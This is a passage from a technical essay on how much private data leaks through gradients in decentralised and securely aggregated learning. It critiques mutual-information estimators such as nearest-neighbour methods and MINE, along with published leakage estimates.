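This threshold is specific to the network and the attack. A variance of 10⁻⁵ is a standard deviation of about 0.003, and whether that is large depends on the size of the gradient. If the unknown noise had the same variance as a Gaussian gradient, half a bit would leak in each independent direction, or 500 bits for a gradient that varies in 1,000 directions. A better attack may be able to use the information that still leaks. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional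 Diffusion Models* (2025) combines gradient inversion with an image generator and concludes that adding noise alone is not enough to protect gradients, although its reconstructions also get worse as the noise grows. In the peer-to-peer protocol, the adversary cannot average the noise away over many rounds, because the noise is the same in every round.

The remaining tests compared full gradients with the changes and sums:

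- **Rounds.** Images from full gradients had higher SSIM scores in every round. Their quality stayed fairly stable over about 900 rounds, while images from successive changes became much worse later in training, when the gradients hardly changed.
- **Images per node.** With 1, 2, 4 or 8 images per node, full gradients always gave better reconstructions than changes, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10.
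- **Size of the component.** Reconstructions from gradient sums got worse as the honest component grew from 2 to 4 and 8 nodes, even though the attacker knew the labels.
- **Membership inference.** Ten nodes shared 4,000 shopping records and trained a network with four layers. The attack worked better on full gradients than on gradient sums.
- **Corrupt nodes.** As more nodes became corrupt, the results of both kinds of attack moved closer together. With one honest node left, gradient inversion did equally well in both systems.

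Labels account for part of the difference. An attacker who has the full gradient of a single image can read the label from the signs of the last layer's entries. This doesn't work with only the change in the gradient, so the attacker has to try every label and keep the one that fits best. Tests with two larger networks, two more image sets and two other inversion attacks generally showed the same ranking. In separate training runs with eight or ten nodes, the peer-to-peer models were about as accurate as the server-based ones.

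### Worse images, but perhaps the same information

These attacks suggest a privacy gap, but they do not measure mutual information. For the simplest network in the tests, there may be no gap.

The network's first layer connects every input to every neuron, so dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers a single image x from a full gradient. The change in gradients between two rounds also reveals x. If the bias gradient goes from c to c′, the weight gradient changes by (c′ − c)·x, and dividing by c′ − c gives x. The adversary needs a first layer with biases and one neuron whose bias gradient has changed. Without biases, the adversary can still recover the image up to a scale factor.

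A node with one image is therefore as exposed in this network as in logistic regression. The lower SSIM scores for one image per node must come from the attack, which searches for the image instead of using the division. For two or more images, the changes in the first layer are weighted sums of the images, as the full gradients are, and it is harder to tell whether the full gradients contain additional information.

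One of the paper's tests supports the same conclusion. Giving the attacker both the changes and the sum did not improve the reconstructions. An additional observation cannot lower the mutual information, so this result is stronger evidence about the search than about what the observations contain.

The comparison over rounds also underestimates the adversary, because it uses only changes between successive rounds. These do shrink as training converges, but the noise is the same throughout, so the adversary can compare any two rounds. Large networks often fit every training record almost perfectly by the end. A node's final gradient g_i(T) is then close to zero, and

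g_i(t) − g_i(T) ≈ g_i(t)

gives the adversary nearly the full gradient of any earlier round t. The final noisy gradient likewise consists almost entirely of the noise N_i, which the adversary can subtract from all the others. The individual gradients stay well hidden only if they remain clearly different from zero at the end, for example because the nodes' data pull the shared model in different directions. Training has to bring only their sum to zero.

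Later work by members of the group has not settled how large the gap is. In a 2025 survey, Li and colleagues describe optimisation-based peer-to-peer learning as surprisingly little explored and call for more research. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (2025) also trains models with PDMM, but examines how well training withstands nodes that send false updates.

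## Can the leak be measured in a real training run?

The formulas so far do not give a usable number of bits for training a typical neural network. An analyst could instead try to estimate the privacy loss from samples, by repeating the training many times and recording the private data and the adversary's view each time. The mutual information of two variables is the average, over the pairs that actually occur, of

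ln [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))] nats

The ratio compares the probability of a pair with the probability it would have if the variables were independent. The analyst has to estimate both probabilities from the samples.

Estimating mutual information gets much harder as the number of dimensions grows. The obvious method divides the space into cells and counts the samples in each. With ten cells per dimension, two variables of five numbers each need 10¹⁰ cells, and almost all of them stay empty. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman write in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) that traditional methods often fail when the two variables together have more than about ten dimensions. The gradient of even a small image network has tens of thousands of dimensions.

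### Nearest-neighbour estimation

In 2004, Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, replaced fixed cells with neighbourhoods that adapt to the data. For each of N sampled pairs (x, y), their method:

1. finds the distance to the k-th nearest other pair, where the distance between two pairs is the larger of their distances in x and in y
2. counts the samples whose x lies within that distance, whatever their y, which gives n_x
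3. does the same for y, which gives n_y

The estimate is

ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)] nats

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs in which x and y are independent, and k = 3. A neighbourhood that holds 3 pairs typically covers about 55 x-values and 55 y-values, because (55/1000)² is about 3/1000. The terms nearly cancel, so the estimate is close to zero. If x and y move together, the three nearest pairs lie in a narrower window, so the counts are smaller and the estimate is higher.

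The counts can't fall below k − 1, so the estimate can't exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k). It reaches this ceiling when y is an exact copy of x. For continuous data the true value is then infinite, but the method returns a modest number that depends only on N and k. For k = 3:

| Samples | Estimate for an exact copy, in bits |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 8.6 (6.0 nats) |
| 10,000 | 12.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 18.6 |

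Finite curves for such cases, like the loss ratios in *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, therefore reflect the sample size. With k = 3, a true loss of 0.085 bit would appear as 1.0 percent of full disclosure with the paper's 1,000 samples and as 0.7 percent with 10,000, although the correct ratio is zero.

Large finite values cause the same difficulty. In *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) proved that the number of samples these methods need grows exponentially with the true mutual information. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1, and y equals x plus uniform noise between 0 and one millionth. The true mutual information is 19.9 bits, and by their theorem, an estimate with k = 1 needs at least 900,000 samples to come within 0.1 nat of it. They propose a correction that fits a narrow,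 tilted box around the neighbours, which helps when y is a smooth function of x plus noise.

### The neural estimator MINE

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced an estimator called MINE, which trains a neural network to tell true pairs from mismatched ones. It uses a formula by Donsker and Varadhan:

I(X; Y) = maximum over T of { average of T(x, y) over true pairs − ln [average of e^T(x, y) over mismatched pairs] }

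T is any function that scores each pair. A mismatched pair combines the x of one sample with the y of another, so its two parts are independent. The best T is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio given at the start of this section. Every other T gives a lower value, so the formula never overestimates as long as both averages are exact.

MINE uses a network for T and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of true pairs.
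2. Shuffle the y-values to make mismatched pairs.
3. Score all the pairs and put the two averages into the formula.
4. Adjust the network's weights to raise the result.

The estimate is the value at which the result stops rising. Small batches distort the gradient of the logarithm, so Belghazi and colleagues smooth one of the averages over successive batches.

A fair bit and its copy show how the formula works. Let T be t when the two bits are equal and 0 when they differ. True pairs always score t, while mismatched pairs score t half the time and 0 otherwise. The formula gives t − ln[(e^t + 1)/2] nats, which is 0.93 bits for t = 3 and approaches the correct value of 1 bit as t grows.

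In tests with two 20-dimensional Gaussian variables, MINE came much closer to the true value than nearest-neighbour estimation did.

### The experiments of Elkordy and colleagues

In 2022, Elkordy and colleagues used MINE to estimate how much a securely aggregated sum reveals about one user's update. They split two datasets among 50 users, giving each user 1,200 handwritten digits from MNIST or 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Between 2 and 50 users took part in a round.

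The researchers kept the model's weights fixed while collecting samples within a round. Every user shuffled its images, picked a batch and computed its update. These updates and their sum formed one sample. The researchers repeated this K times but did not report the value of K. They then used a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons to estimate the mutual information between one user's update and the sum.

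They divided the result by the entropy of the batch, using 567 bits per MNIST image and 1,403 bits per CIFAR-10 image. The estimate fell as the number of users grew in every setting they tried, including when users held different kinds of images, a case their theorem does not cover. The table gives their figures for more than 20 users, converted back to bits.

| Images | Batch size | Share of the batch's entropy | In bits |
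|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | about 4% | about 360 |
| MNIST | 32 | below 2% | below 360 |
| MNIST | 256 | below 1% | below 1,450 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | about 12% | about 2,700 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | below 5% | below 2,200 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | below 1% | below 3,600 |

Elkordy and colleagues conclude that larger batches reduce the leak, but they measure the leak as a share of an entropy that is proportional to batch size. If the leak stayed at 360 bits, its share would fall from 4 percent to 0.25 percent as the batch size rose from 16 to 256, with no gain in privacy for the user. The published percentages are compatible with a constant leak, and the main term of their theorem does not depend on batch size.

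The estimate for several rounds used the mutual information between a user's whole dataset and one long vector containing the sums from all rounds. This total grew about linearly with the number of rounds. When users sent one gradient per round, training a linear model on MNIST to 85 percent accuracy leaked 0.11 percent of the dataset's entropy, or about 750 bits. When users first trained on all their local data, it leaked 0.058 percent, or about 390 bits. Sending single gradients leaked less per round but needed more rounds.

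Some of the single-round estimates are impossibly high. While the samples are collected, each user's dataset and the model's weights stay fixed, so the only uncertainty about an update is which images are in the batch. Choosing 16 images out of 1,200 has an entropy of about 119 bits, and choosing 16 out of 1,000 has about 115 bits. No observation can reveal more about the update than these amounts, but the estimates are about 360 and 2,700 bits.

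MINE can overshoot like this because its guarantee holds only for exact averages. With limited samples, a large enough network can memorise the true pairs and give them ever higher scores while keeping the mismatched pairs' scores low.

### The limit of McAllester and Stratos

The second term of MINE's formula is especially sensitive to rare events. Suppose that, in the sample, the network gives every true pair a score of 20 and every mismatched pair a score of 0. The estimate is then 20 nats. If one in a thousand of all mismatched pairs would also score 20, including them at that rate would raise the average of e^T to about 485,000 and lower the result to 6.9 nats, which is ln 1000. A sample of 1,000 mismatched pairs has a 37 percent chance of containing none of these pairs, so finding none does not rule them out.

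McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that all estimators face a similar limit. They consider any method that computes a lower bound from N samples and is right at least 99 percent of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. On any data, with probability at least 96 percent, the bound it returns is no higher than

2 ln N + 5 nats

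This limit is 27 bits for a thousand samples and 47 bits for a million. Belghazi and colleagues published a theorem that MINE needs far fewer samples, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in its proof.

The reason for the limit is easiest to see when X is discrete, because mutual information then cannot exceed the entropy of X. Suppose all N sampled values of X are different. They could come from a set of 10¹⁰⁰ equally likely values, or from a random selection of only 100·N² of those values, since N draws from such a selection rarely contain a repeat. The samples look the same in both cases, so a method that must be right in the second case cannot give an estimate above ln(100·N²), which is 2 ln N + 4.6 nats.

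Certifying a leak of 360 bits in this way would take more than 10⁵² samples. The limit also applies to the entropies that Elkordy and colleagues divided by, because they estimated those with MINE too. With all 60,000 MNIST training images, a lower bound on the entropy without assumptions about the distribution can't exceed about 39 bits, but they report 567 bits per image. Their percentages are therefore ratios of two uncertain estimates.

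A large estimate may still be correct, but the theorem shows that the samples alone cannot guarantee it. Assumptions about the distribution can help. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) gives an error bound for neural estimators when the data has bounded values and a sufficiently regular distribution. For d dimensions and n samples, one term of the bound grows as d^(3/2)/√n. The CIFAR-10 network of Elkordy and colleagues has 82,554 weights, so an update and a sum together have about 165,000 dimensions. Even without the constants and logarithmic factors, bringing this term down to 1 would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ samples.

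Upper limits on entropy are easier to obtain. McAllester and Stratos show that the average code length of the data under any fixed probability model is never below the entropy and can be estimated accurately from a moderate number of samples. They estimate mutual information as H(X) − H(X|Y), fitting one model that ignores Y for the first term and another that uses Y for the second. The difference between two upper limits can be too high or too low, so this estimate has no guarantee.

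### Can the trends be right if the values are wrong?

McAllester and Stratos also compared estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, for which the true mutual information is known. They trained each estimator for 3,000 steps on 128 samples per step, using the settings that brought its result closest to the true value.

| True value, in bits | MINE | Difference of entropies, Gaussian model |
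|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 13.5 | 26.5 |
| 153 | 50 | 150 |

MINE ranked the three cases correctly, but its estimates were 62 percent of the smallest true value and only 33 percent of the largest. The true value grew 26-fold across the table, while the estimate grew 13-fold. An estimator can therefore rank settings correctly even when its absolute values are wrong, provided that its error changes less from one setting to the next than the true value does.

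The experiments of Elkordy and colleagues probably do not meet this condition. Their theorem assumes that gradients vary continuously, but their sampling procedure allows each user only a finite number of updates. If user 1 can send 0.31 or 0.58 and user 2 can send 0.12 or 0.77, the four possible sums are 0.43, 1.08, 0.70 and 1.35. These all differ, so the sum reveals both choices. The same almost certainly holds for updates with thousands of entries, even with 50 users. The true mutual information in the experiment would then stay near the entropy of the batch choice, about 119 bits for 16 MNIST images, however many users took part.

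The estimates fell anyway. A likely explanation is that one user's contribution is harder for a small network to detect when the sum contains more updates. The curves match the theorem's 1/N trend, but they are weak evidence for it.

### Estimators and benchmarks since 2025

Abdelaleem and colleagues add checks that show when a neural estimate is unreliable. During training, they also compute the estimate on held-out samples, where it rises at first and then collapses as the network starts to memorise. They use the training estimate from the point where the held-out estimate peaks. They then repeat the procedure on halves, thirds and smaller parts of the data. If the results change linearly as the parts shrink, they extrapolate to an unlimited sample and give an error range. If not, they report that the estimate has failed.

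The method can work with few samples. In one test, two variables of 500 numbers each shared 4 bits through ten hidden dimensions, and 256 samples were enough for a nearly exact estimate. In another, each sample was a pair of distorted images of the same digit. The images shared only the digit's identity, which is 3.3 bits, and 16,384 pairs gave an estimate of 3.13 ± 0.12 bits.

The estimate works much less well when the dependence is weak and involves many dimensions. With 4 bits spread over 100 hidden dimensions, or 0.04 bit in each, it recovered only part of the information even from about 100,000 samples. Secure aggregation produces this kind of dependence. For example, a sum of 20 updates leaks 0.037 bit per direction, over perhaps thousands of directions.

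*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compares nearest-neighbour methods, network scoring methods such as MINE, and newer methods based on diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and the newer methods calculate mutual information from how much the noise removal differs between true pairs and independent ones.

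No type of estimator was best in every setting. Nearest-neighbour methods outperformed MINE and similar estimators in low dimensions and took less computation, but whole images required too much computation for them to be practical. The scoring methods worked with small samples when the true mutual information was low, but failed when it was high. Diffusion methods handled high mutual information and many dimensions better, but tended to overestimate when there were few samples.

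Foresti and colleagues created image pairs with known mutual information by matching pictures from the same class, or pictures whose brightness they had linked. The class pairings reach at most 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. For CIFAR-10, they found the raw pixels too difficult and used a short summary of each image from a trained network. These tests make it easier to choose an estimator for a few bits, but they do not validate estimates of hundreds of bits between gradients.

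### What attacks can show

An attack's measured success rate gives a lower bound on the leak, with no need to estimate densities. Suppose a balanced membership attack is right in 900 of 1,000 independent trials. Allowing for sampling error, its true success rate is at least about 88 percent. The earlier inequality between bits and success rates then implies that the view leaks at least 0.47 bit about membership.

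An analyst can demonstrate much larger leaks by planting secrets in the training data. Suppose the analyst adds a new string of 100 random bits to a participant's data in each of 100 training runs, and an attack recovers the whole string in 95 of them. The true success rate is at least about 89 percent, which implies a leak of at least 88 bits. A method that works for every distribution could not certify more than about 20 bits from 100 samples. This limit, from McAllester and Stratos, does not apply here because the analyst chose the secret's distribution and knows it exactly.

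Image-quality scores are harder to interpret. A reconstruction that resembles the original shows a leak only if the attacker could not have produced an equally good image without the view. For a handwritten digit from a known set, a typical example of the right digit may score well. To convert the score into bits, the analyst has to know how well the best guess made without the view would score.

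Elkordy and colleagues ran gradient inversion on the summed updates and found that, as more users joined, the quality of the reconstructed images fell at almost the same rate as the MINE estimate. They take this as evidence that their estimates reflect practical risk. However, both methods rely on an optimiser to find a weak signal in a sum and can miss information that is there.

When an attack does no better than guessing, the lower bound it gives is zero, which is compatible with any leak.
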